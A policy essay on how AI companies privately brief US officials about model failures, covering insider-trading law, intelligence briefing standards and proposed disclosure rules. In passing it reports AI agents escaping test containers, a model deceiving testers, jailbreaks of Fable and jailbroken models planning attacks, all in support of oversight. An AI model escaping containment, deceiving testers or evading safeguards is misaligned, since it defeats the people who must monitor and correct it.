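Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. An official who learns that an Anthropic model has escaped its test environment could therefore make a lot of money by trading the company's shares before the public finds out. The reporting on the 2026 briefings contains no accusation that any official did this.

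The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012 (STOCK Act) covers the executive branch, including the president, as well as members of Congress. It makes clear that officials owe the government and the public a duty of trust when they learn important nonpublic information through their jobs. Trading on such information breaches that duty and can count as insider trading. Prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC can seek a penalty of up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided.

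The information must be "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the probability of the event against its likely size. Suppose an official hears about a failure that has a 20% chance of delaying Anthropic's next model, and that a delay would cut the company's value by 5%. The expected loss is 1% of the company's value, or about $17.5 billion. No fixed percentage makes a fact material, but many investors would want to know about this failure.

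The official is not allowed to sell Anthropic shares before the news comes out. Trading in other companies could also be illegal. The news might be material to Amazon's shareholders, for example, because Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic. An official who hears about a failure at one developer might also be tempted to buy shares in its competitor. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for using confidential news about one company to trade in another. Officials' plans can matter to investors too. On the afternoon of June 12, several officials knew that the government was about to restrict Anthropic's models, and that knowledge would have been valuable to an investor in Anthropic or Amazon.

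The official cannot legally avoid the ban by tipping off someone else. In ordinary insider trading cases, prosecutors generally have to show that the tipper got a personal benefit, although the Supreme Court held in *Salman v. United States* (2016) that giving the information as a gift to a relative or friend who trades is enough. Tips about government plans are harder to prosecute. In one case, an employee of the federal Medicare agency told a consultant about planned payment cuts, and hedge funds traded on the news. The jury acquitted the defendants of the charges that required a personal benefit but convicted some of them of other kinds of fraud. In 2022 an appeals court threw out the main fraud convictions because an agency's regulatory plans are not "property" under those laws. A company's own secrets are more likely to count as property.

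Federal ethics rules are broader than the criminal law because they forbid officials from using nonpublic information for their own gain or anyone else's, even if the information isn't material. A separate 2010 law forbids federal employees from using such information to profit from futures and swaps. These may include many bets on prediction markets, such as a bet on a model's release date.

An official can also have a conflict of interest without trading. A criminal law forbids most executive-branch officials to take part in a decision that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The main exemption covers small holdings, up to $15,000 of listed shares when the decision concerns a particular company. An adviser with $50,000 of Anthropic stock would normally have to stay out of a decision to restrict Anthropic's models, even if the adviser had no plans to sell.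 The law does not apply to the president or vice president.

The STOCK Act also bars senior officials who file public financial reports from buying shares in an initial public offering on terms that ordinary investors cannot get. This prevents a company from rewarding a helpful official with a reserved block of shares just before trading begins. They must also report most trades over $1,000 within 45 days, so the public can eventually see that an official sold shares on a certain day, but nobody has to report what companies told the official that week.

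### Why the fair disclosure rule seldom applies

The SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") might seem to forbid a listed company from telling an official important news before telling the public. The SEC adopted it in 2000 to stop companies from giving favored analysts and large investors a head start. A company that deliberately gives such people material information must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish promptly, usually within 24 hours.

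But the rule applies only to certain listeners, mainly brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and shareholders who seem likely to trade on the news. An official who takes a call as part of the job isn't on the list, so Anthropic can brief the Treasury secretary about a failure without telling the market. The rule could cover an official who owns shares in the company, but the company would have to disclose the failure only if it could reasonably foresee that the official would trade, and it can normally expect an official to obey the STOCK Act.

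The exemption makes sense because if every warning to the government required a press release, companies would give fewer warnings, and attackers would learn about an unfixed flaw at the same time as officials. The SEC's rule also doesn't cover an official who passes the news to a hedge fund, since the official isn't speaking for the company. Only the insider trading and ethics rules can deal with that.

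Going public gives Anthropic one new duty that can shorten the period in which officials know more than investors. A listed American company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The rule would cover an agent that seriously compromised Anthropic's own network. It might not cover an agent that broke into another company's systems, and it would not cover a model that lied to its testers without compromising any systems or data.

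These rules are hard to enforce because investigators have to show what an official knew at the time of a trade. Richard Burr, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold up to $1.7 million of stock in February 2020, a week before the markets began to collapse over the coronavirus. He had access to private briefings on the virus but said he relied only on public news when he decided to sell. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2021 without charges, and the SEC took no action after its own. At least one of the Senate's coronavirus briefings was publicly announced and had a known date. If an AI company briefed an official in an unrecorded call, investigators might not even learn that the briefing had happened.

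## How classified threat briefings differ

Intelligence agencies also warn officials in secret about dangers. Unlike a company that calls the White House about a model, they must follow written rules on how to support a claim, how to report disagreement and which members of Congress to tell. The government tightened those rules after failures in the early 2000s involving Iraq's weapons and a secret surveillance program.

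### How a threat reaches the president

If a foreign hacking group planned to use a stolen AI model against American power companies, the first sign might be a message the NSA intercepted or a remark an informant passed to the CIA. The agency that collected it would write a raw report, which records what the source said without judging whether it is true.

Analysts then compare the report with whatever else the government knows. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this work in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203. Analysis must be objective, timely, independent of politics and informed by all available sources. It must also meet nine more detailed standards, several of which would help an official who is hearing about an AI model. Analysts must:

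- describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible bias
- separate what a source reported from what they themselves assume or conclude
- explain how uncertain they are and what would change their minds
- consider other explanations of the same facts
- point out when a judgment differs from an earlier one, and why

The directive gives fixed meanings to words about probability. "Likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might think an attack on the power companies is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant. The directive bars analysts from stating the two in the same sentence because readers tend to confuse them.

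Other agencies with relevant knowledge normally review an important draft. For example, the Energy Department might doubt that hackers could get into a power plant's control systems. If the disagreement is significant, the president's advisers should hear about it.

The most important judgments may go into the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles for the president and a few senior officials. A briefer can present the articles in person and take questions back to the analysts. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up to investigate the intelligence failure over Iraq, recommended in 2005 that the director of national intelligence oversee the brief and make sure it showed sharp disagreements between agencies. The commission thought dissent should not appear only in longer reports, because the daily articles influenced policymakers so much.

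Under ODNI's *ICD 190*, agencies can send the president and the National Security Council an immediate alert, called a CRITIC, about an urgent event instead of waiting for the next morning's brief. These alerts can cover some cyberattacks. An agency should send one even if it hasn't confirmed the event or doubts that it is serious enough, whereas an AI company with the same doubts can wait.

The articles in the daily brief stay on file, along with the reports behind them. Investigators can sometimes read them, though the public may have to wait decades. In 2004 the White House declassified the brief of August 6, 2001, which had warned Bush about Osama bin Laden five weeks before the September 11 attacks, so the public could read what Bush had read.

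### Warning the person in danger

Under a separate rule, Directive 191, an agency with "credible and specific information" about a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015). The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. Agencies can withhold a warning that would unduly endanger their staff, sources or operations, and they need not warn someone who already knows about the threat. They can also warn anonymously.

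Congress has since added a requirement to keep records. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, an agency that warns an American inside the country must immediately tell the director of the FBI, who must keep a record of the notice.

The duty is narrow and would not require an agency to warn Hugging Face that AI agents were about to steal its data, because nobody's life was at risk. Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether agencies comply. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and ODNI refused to confirm or deny that they had any records about warning him, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*.

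### What Congress must hear

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and to report any illegal ones promptly. *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, also in the U.S. Code, places a similar duty on agency heads, including a duty to report significant failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why the failure matters.

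The law allows more secrecy for covert actions, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without revealing its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must normally approve such an action in a written finding and report it to both congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may limit the report to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this exception to a 1980 law.

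A president who uses the exception must give the eight leaders written reasons. The president must also tell the other committee members that the leaders have received a notice and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must give all of them access or explain again why not. The president must also keep a record of which members received the notice and on what date.

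Congress added several of these safeguards in 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers had described some earlier notices as oral, often cursory, and limited to a few committee leaders and one or two senior staff members. The same description would fit many private briefings about AI.

The duty to inform Congress could apply indirectly to some of those briefings. Officials said in June that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings on Fable. Amazon's call to Bessent would not count as an intelligence activity, but the NSA's work might, and either intelligence committee could then demand to see what the agency found.

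### The two kinds of briefing compared

| | Classified threat briefing | Company's private briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Teller's interest | An agency sells no product, but has a budget, past judgments and relations with the president to protect | The company can gain or lose a great deal of money |
| Checking | Analysts compare sources, and other agencies review important drafts | None, unless the official arranges it |
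| Dissent | Analysts must report significant disagreements between agencies | The company decides whether to mention its own doubters |
| Record | Written, but secret | Often none |
| Notice to Congress | Required for intelligence activities and significant failures | Not required |
| Penalties for misleading | None in Directive 203 or the notification laws, though general laws apply | General laws on false statements |

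The two systems differ least on penalties. The federal law on false statements applies to both an analyst and a chief executive, but neither is likely to go to prison for leaving out an inconvenient fact. The analyst is more likely to get caught, because ODNI reviews hundreds of finished reports and has to tell Congress what it finds. Analysts can also complain in confidence to ODNI's independent ombuds if they think a superior has distorted their work for political reasons.

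Amazon's warning shows what the analytic standards could add. An analyst reporting the same finding would have had to mention that Amazon both owned part of Anthropic and competed with it. The analyst would also have separated what Amazon had found, a way past Fable's safeguards, from what officials feared, that hackers could use a similar method to reach the full abilities of Mythos. The analyst would then have had to estimate how likely that was. Bessent might have read that it was "unlikely", meaning a chance of 20% to 45%, and why some experts disagreed.

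A classified threat briefing would have taken longer than a phone call, but officials had about a day to decide, and analysts often write for the next morning's brief. The NSA may have given officials something similar, although nobody has published it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The classified system already had review, recorded dissent and written reports when it made one of its worst mistakes in October 2002. The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) began with the view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the American-led invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

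*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) explains that an estimate of this kind is supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment of a subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff later reviewed more than 45,000 documents and interviewed over 200 people to find out what had gone wrong. The committee unanimously found that most of the key judgments were overstated or lacked support in the raw reports, according to conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute. It also found that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty and had suffered from "group think", presuming that Iraq had active weapons programs.

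The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented on Iraq's nuclear program, and the key judgments included a note on where to find its view. Most agencies thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else.

The WMD Commission warned that a phrase such as "most agencies believe" can hide that the agency in the minority knows more about the subject. One senior intelligence official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department. The estimate was also 90 pages long, almost twice the average, which discouraged officials from reading past the summary and made it seem that plenty of evidence supported it.

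The daily brief had the same problems, but worse. According to the commission, its articles often did not mention any uncertainty, and some had headlines more alarming than the text. They used information from a known fabricator months after another part of the system had warned about him. They also credited several sources for claims that rested very heavily on one. The White House (2005) cited the commission to argue that Bush had not seen markedly different intelligence from Congress, and quoted its description of the daily reports as "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate.

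Officials' questions could also distort the brief. When one reader asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another article. Other readers saw many articles on the subject and could overestimate its importance.

Both problems can arise when companies call officials. The other companies that reportedly called about Fable may have made Amazon's one finding look like six separate findings. An official who shows a strong interest in hacking will probably also get more calls about hacking and fewer about deception.

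Secrecy then hid the analysts' doubts. The government published an unclassified version of the estimate, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared with the classified one. The classified text introduced a claim about biological weapons with "We judge", but the public text stated it as fact. The public version also omitted dissents by the Energy Department, the State Department and the Air Force. Outside centrifuge experts therefore had little chance to support the Energy Department before the war.

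The 2002 failure shows that an agency can review a claim, record dissent and still mislead its readers. It does not show that the present rules don't work, because ODNI first issued the standards in Directive 203 in 2007, after Congress had ordered an overhaul of intelligence. Investigators were at least able to use the written record to establish within two years which claims had been wrong and who had objected. Anyone investigating Jassy's call to Bessent would have to start by asking both men what they remembered.

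### Senator Rockefeller's letter

After the September 11 attacks, Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if it had reason to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. On July 17, 2003, administration officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day.

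CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* quotes Rockefeller's letter to Cheney: "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities." Rockefeller noted that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. The security rules also prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, according to the longer excerpt in Media Matters (2006). He told Cheney that he would keep a copy in a secure place, UPI (2005) reported. He released the letter in December 2005, after The New York Times revealed the program.

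The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, harshly criticized Rockefeller, saying of the powers available to a senator that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools," according to The Washington Times (2005). Roberts recalled no objections from Rockefeller at the many briefings they attended together, and said Rockefeller had often expressed support for the program to Cheney. Rockefeller could also have raised his concerns with the other members who knew about the program.

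Roberts had a point about the last of these. But the other members were not technicians either, and none could have brought in an expert without the administration's permission. Even if Rockefeller did support the program in conversation, he identified a real weakness in his letter, which was that he had to judge a technical and legal question with help only from the people who wanted him to approve.

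Participants in the briefings also disagreed about what they had heard. Bob Graham, a former Democratic chairman of the committee, remembered a "fairly mechanical" discussion and nothing about spying on people in the United States. Two Democratic leaders in the Senate, Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, said officials had withheld important details. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, said she had objected in writing but could not show anyone the letter because it was classified.

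The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes an emergency meeting at the White House on March 10, 2004, where officials told the eight congressional leaders about a legal dispute over the program. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, took notes and later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle denied this, and the notes did not settle the disagreement. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders because they considered that outside the scope of their review.

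The administration's right to tell so few people is doubtful. The law that allows notice to eight leaders covers covert actions and excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The administration could rely instead on a general clause that lets agencies show "due regard" for protecting their sources and methods, a phrase agencies can interpret very broadly.

### Secrecy inside the government

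The secrecy affected the administration's own experts too. For about a year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about the program. Jay Bybee, who ran the office for much of that time, learned about Yoo's work from the press years later. Other lawyers in the office normally check each opinion, but none of them could check Yoo's.

After Yoo left in 2003, his successors found serious faults in his legal analysis. He had argued that Congress never meant its surveillance law to restrict the president in wartime, but he had not mentioned the section that let the government skip warrants for only the first 15 days after a declaration of war. He had also not accurately described some of the surveillance activities. Several senior officials nearly resigned over the dispute that followed. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded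 that the limits on access had prevented a proper legal review.

The program also shows that an intelligence agency can have an interest in alarming its readers. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and each renewal came with a memo on the terrorist threat. Staff who later worked on these memos called them the "scary memos". The first analysts to write them did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally from a senior White House official, saying that terrorists could and would attack the United States again. The memo also recommended renewal, and CIA lawyers asked for more threat information if the case was not compelling enough.

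That may not have been as bad as it sounds. Analysts who wrote the later memos told investigators that the evidence of a threat was overwhelming, and ODNI's inspector general found that the office's process for preparing the memos was reasonable. But the officials who commissioned the warnings wanted a particular answer, as companies often do when they call the White House.

Briefings to Congress became much more frequent after the press revealed the program. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007. Only 17 took place in the four years before the disclosure, or about one every three months. The other 32 took place in the following 13 months, or more than two a month.

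### The April 2026 House briefings

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee two separate classified briefings on their new models. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. A committee aide told Axios, in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, that the briefings covered what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. The briefings also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

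OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed House and Senate committees several times that week and the White House once. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do and what that meant for national security. As with the other briefings that spring, neither the aide nor the companies mentioned misbehavior.

These briefings let congressional staff who may work for either party hear from the companies directly and ask questions, an opportunity Congress lacked in the case of Kratsios's briefing. But classification changed only who could listen and what they could repeat. Directive 203 applies to intelligence agencies' analysis, not to a company's presentation, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to state their confidence, report disagreements among their researchers or describe their interests. The Homeland Security Committee also isn't one of the two committees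 that the president must keep fully informed, so it had no right under those laws to a correction if something proved wrong.

Around the same time, committee members saw a different demonstration, in which someone used jailbroken models to help plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and told reporters that the models needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that most of what he had seen was easy to obtain and that Congress was "light years behind". Members discussed this demonstration publicly, but the public learned about the classified briefings only from an unnamed aide and short statements by the companies.

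### Should all such briefings be classified?

No official or member of Congress appears to have formally proposed classifying every briefing AI companies give about a model's dangers. But the president's June order already classifies the government's test of hacking ability, and officials may want to classify companies' warnings too.

The best reason to classify a briefing is to protect details that attackers could use. If a company tells Bessent exactly how its model broke into a bank's payment system, a leak could let criminals repeat the attack before the bank repairs it. An official who leaks national defense information can face up to ten years in prison, compared with one for leaking a trade secret. Classified meetings also take place in rooms designed to prevent eavesdropping, and only cleared people can attend. That might make a company more candid. Officials could also tell the company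 what foreign hackers are trying to do, which they cannot discuss on an ordinary call.

Classification would protect less than it seems to, because the company already has the information. President Barack Obama's 2009 executive order lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Officials could classify their notes of a call, but the company could still publish the same facts or describe them to investors. To stop that, the government would need the company's agreement or a much stronger law, comparable to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret even when a private person works it out.

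Outside experts would lose the most if these briefings were classified. Moussouris could publicly challenge Amazon's finding on Fable because Anthropic was free to share the report. If the report had been classified, Anthropic could have shown it only to people with both a clearance and the government's permission, so officials would have decided who could criticize it. Few independent researchers who study deception in AI models are likely to have a clearance, since most have never needed one.

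Classification could also keep the warning from the people who have to fix the problem. A large bank may employ someone with a clearance, but a small hospital probably does not, and a volunteer who maintains open-source software is unlikely to have one. The government would have to write an unclassified version for them, which could easily leave out doubts, as the unclassified version of the Iraq estimate did.

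A company might prefer to disclose an embarrassing failure in a classified briefing because the officials who attended could not repeat what they heard, even if the company then gave the public a more flattering account. Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders can rarely detect violations because they cannot see the information. With CAISI no longer publishing its evaluations, they would have even less to compare with the company's account.

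Officials could classify only the details that would help an attacker, such as a jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw, since secrecy is easier to justify for those than for misbehavior. Outside researchers are best placed to question the rest, including how often a model deceived its testers and whether the company noticed. If officials classified the whole briefing because of one dangerous page, the people briefed would be in much the same position as Rockefeller, who had a secret he could not evaluate and nobody independent to ask.

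## Disclosure rules that would serve oversight

A warning about an AI model helps oversight if it arrives while someone can still act on it and if someone other than the person who gave it can check it. Senator Rockefeller heard about the surveillance program from the people who wanted his approval, and he could not ask an expert about it. An official who takes a call about an AI model can ask anyone, but often has no evidence to show them. The warning should also reach more than one branch of government, so that one official can't suppress it, and the public should get it as soon as publication would no longer help an attacker.

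The private briefings of 2026 sometimes came early, but they seldom met the other needs of oversight. Six rules would help. Each has a working precedent in another field and at least one serious objection. None would require a company to contact officials, so they would supplement rather than replace reporting laws such as SB 53.

### A written note of every briefing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasters and telephone companies, and it routinely talks to them in private. Lawyers call such contacts "ex parte" because the other interested parties are absent. In 1977 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's rules on pay cable television and criticized officials for holding private talks throughout the process without recording them. The court had ordered the commission to list those contacts, and the list ran to 60 pages, according to the FCC's *Amendment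 of the Commission’s Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011). The judges accepted informal talks, which they called the "bread and butter" of administration, but they wanted a summary of each one in the public file.

The rule that followed, *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an outsider who speaks to decision-makers to file a memo within two business days. The memo must name everyone who took part and summarize the data and arguments, and a list of topics isn't enough. The officials who were present get copies, and staff can demand corrections. A company can keep confidential material out of the public version, but the commission still receives it. In the last days before a vote, the commission bans most such contacts, and the memo for any it permits is due the same day.

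Compliance was uneven at first. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that most of the filings it examined seemed adequate, but one did not identify the organization the speaker represented and others only cited earlier comments. The FCC tightened the rule in 2011 and let its enforcement staff fine violators. AT&T had argued that summarizing every argument would be repetitive and burdensome, but an association of telecommunications officials thought the burden was minimal and that groups with few resources would benefit most.

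Congress could likewise require an AI company that calls an official to write a note of the call. The note would then exist whether the company called the chief of staff or the Treasury, and Congress could avoid a fight over whether it may tell a president's advisers to take notes. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure by lobbyists in 1954, which would help answer a company's objection that the duty burdens its right to petition the government. The note should identify the model, separate what the caller saw from what the caller inferred, and declare any stake the caller has in the developer or its competitors. In 2011, the FCC considered requiring outsiders to disclose whose interests they represent, but put off the decision.

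An exemption for national security could defeat such a disclosure rule. The FCC's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings*, another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts contacts that involve classified information or a military or foreign affairs function. Officials could apply that description to almost any call about a model that can hack. Jassy's call led to an export control, so it might well have been exempt. The FCC's exemption for emergencies that threaten lives or a lot of property is a better pattern to follow. The caller can skip the memo, but staff must promptly put a summary in the record. An AI rule could likewise require officials to keep a note of the call but let them keep it secret.

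The FCC's rule also depends on an open case with a file for the memo. A chief executive who calls an official about a model usually has no case pending, so an AI rule would have to apply to the conversation itself. It could require disclosure whenever the official learned enough to ask a specific follow-up question.

### The same evidence for technical testers

Because a note of the call doesn't show whether the caller was right, the company should also send CAISI the evidence within a day or so: the prompts, the model's answers, the model version, and the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. CAISI already has agreements to build on. In May the Commerce Department announced new ones for testing powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

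This rule would do more than the others to discourage selective disclosure, because an executive who wanted to describe only the best three of 20 results would know that testers were about to see all 20.

CAISI may not be able to do this job, however, because it has little money and some of its leaders may soon report to the same officials who receive the private briefings. Sending the evidence to a second body, such as the NSA or Britain's AI Security Institute, would help, although the White House has reportedly asked companies to delay sharing with the British institute.

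Executives might also say less on the phone if every remark created a week's work for their engineers. The rule could avoid this by covering only existing evidence, so a company with an early suspicion would not have to run new tests to support it.

### Notice to Congress

Under a 2014 law, federal agencies must tell Congress about a major cybersecurity incident within seven days of having good reason to think it happened. A similar rule could require an official who hears about serious model misbehavior or a dangerous capability to send the company's note to a few committees within a week. Each committee's chair and senior member from the other party would receive it.

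Members of Congress now have to ask companies, which can decline to answer. In August, Representative Casar's group sent questions to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had not addressed how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year, or whether it had told "any government body, affected party, or the public". With a file of notes, Congress could find out for itself what the company had told executive-branch officials.

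A White House would object that each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that some members would use a company's admission against it. A developer with enemies on the committee might stop briefing officials. That risk is real, but the present arrangement doesn't keep secrets well either. Reporters learned of several of the 2026 conversations within a week, even though Congress had not been notified.

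A notice alone could also leave members as helpless as Rockefeller was. They would need permission to show it to technical staff and to question CAISI's testers about it.

### A right of reply for the accused developer

When one company warns officials about another's model, the model's developer should see the accusation and have a chance to answer. The FCC grants a limited version of this right. When a vote is near, others can reply in writing to a private presentation by the end of the next business day, but only on the issues it raised.

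The Securities and Exchange Commission goes further. Before its staff recommend charges, they usually send the target a "Wells notice" that outlines the likely case, and the target can submit a written defense. Some recipients never face charges. The practice dates from the 1970s.

Officials may not have time to wait for a developer's reply if a dangerous model is already in public use. The developer could also stall, or argue that a flaw was trivial while attackers used it. In 1908, the Supreme Court considered a simpler case, in which Chicago's inspectors wanted to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten. It allowed them to act without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterward. Under a similar rule for AI, officials could restrict a model at once, but the restriction would lapse after, for example, ten days unless they had considered the developer's reply and answered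 it in writing.

### Publication after a deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software commonly tell the maker first and publish later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws, gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker repairs it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so users can install the repair. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. In 2025 the team also began announcing which product a flaw affects and when the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting the flaw and without technical details.

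Facts about AI models could come out in similar stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by several leading developers, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public gets the main findings, limitations and an outline of the methods. Detailed methods and fully specified threats go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model stay private. The tiers can change with the results. Under a rule like this, the public might learn within weeks that a model had deceived its testers, while only specialists saw the prompts that led it to do so.

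AI developers often can't repair a flaw the way software makers usually can. Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts say every current model is open to some form of jailbreak, with no known technical fix. A method that works on one model may also work on a competitor's, whose developer hasn't heard about it. A rigid 90-day deadline could therefore make an attack public while it still works. The rules could let officials withhold particular details for longer, provided they give written reasons and set a new date each time. Most accounts of misbehavior would not need the extra time.

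### A public log of meetings

British government departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations, including the date, organization and purpose of each. European commissioners and senior Commission officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks.

A log of private briefings would at least let outsiders confirm that a conversation took place, which they can't do for Kratsios and OpenAI. It would also make it easier to notice when a developer hadn't briefed officials. If an agent escaped in May and the log listed no call from its developer until July, a congressional committee would know to ask about the gap first.

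Entries in the British lists may give a meeting's purpose only as "introductory meeting", and departments often publish the lists late. In 2020 David Cameron, a former prime minister, lobbied ministers by text message and telephone for Greensill Capital, a finance company he advised. The public learned of this from newspapers the next year. A log that left out calls and texts would miss many private briefings about model misbehavior.

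Publishing the log quickly also has a drawback now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Investors might sell if they saw that the company had called the Treasury three times in a week, even if every call was about a bank's software order. Publishing it quarterly would avoid most of that problem, and investigators could see the entries before then.

### How nuclear plants report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required much faster reports than any of these rules would. Plant operators must phone the commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. The commission posts short accounts online, usually within days, and withholds details that could help a saboteur. For many events, the operator must also file a written report within 60 days. If further analysis shows that an event didn't need reporting, the operator can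 retract the notice, and the commission publishes the retraction.

Most of these notices describe routine problems such as failed pumps and false alarms, so someone who reads them every week can recognize an unusual event. Outsiders had no such baseline in July 2026, so they could not tell whether the escape of OpenAI's agents was a rare accident or a larger version of an ordinary event.

A comparable system for AI would need an agency that is staffed day and night and has the power to penalize developers for failing to report incidents. The US government has neither for domestic developers. However, Amodei (2026) notes with approval in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has taken steps toward an incident reporting hotline with China.

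### The case for informal calls

Speed is one argument for keeping private briefings as they are, but formal reports can also be fast. Jassy's concern reached a cabinet secretary on the day he first raised it, while California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. But nuclear operators make their formal reports by phone, which is fast because someone always answers. A cabinet secretary can't promise that. Writing a note that evening would not have delayed Jassy's warning.

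Executives may also speak more frankly when nobody is taking notes, but the 2026 cases offer little support for this. No published account of the Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 briefings mentions misbehavior, the subject on which candor matters most.

Aviation offers better evidence that people will put embarrassing facts in writing if they trust that nobody will use the document to punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential written reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about safety problems, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize pilots for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. An AI company has more to lose than a pilot, since its competitors and shareholders would also want to read its report, so pilots' openness doesn't prove that companies would be equally open.

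The most persuasive argument for informal briefings is that some findings are too uncertain for a formal report. Suppose an engineer finds a gap in a model's activity logs and can't tell for a week whether the model deleted the entries or a disk failed. Few companies would report this under a law with penalties, and a regulator would not want thousands of such reports. But an official might reasonably want to know before the company gives the same model a larger task.

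A company could make that call under the new rules if it could label the note "preliminary", give a date for an update, and face no penalty for an honest mistake. Requiring an update would improve on current practice, which requires none.

The written note and the evidence for testers would preserve most of the channel's benefits if both stayed confidential at first. A right of reply would take away none of those benefits when a company was describing its own model. Notice to Congress and a public log would probably make some executives more guarded, though a delay of a week for Congress and three months for the public would reduce this effect. A publication deadline is the hardest rule to reconcile with candor, because the company would know from the start that its words would probably become public. The deadline would do the least harm if it applied only to findings that the company or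 the testers had confirmed.

Companies could still respond to these rules by briefing officials less often. That is a good reason to combine the rules with a duty to report serious model misbehavior, so that companies would also take a risk by staying silent.

### Employees who know what a briefing left out

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from an October 29 letter to Sam Altman from Casar and other House Democrats. The letter cites The New York Times. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the warnings. An official who knew about them in July would have had reason to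 doubt the company's assurances about its monitoring.

The 20 Democrats wrote because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits that had investigated the breach. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for speaking up about safety. The researchers denied giving confidential material to outsiders. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. It is unclear whether he did.

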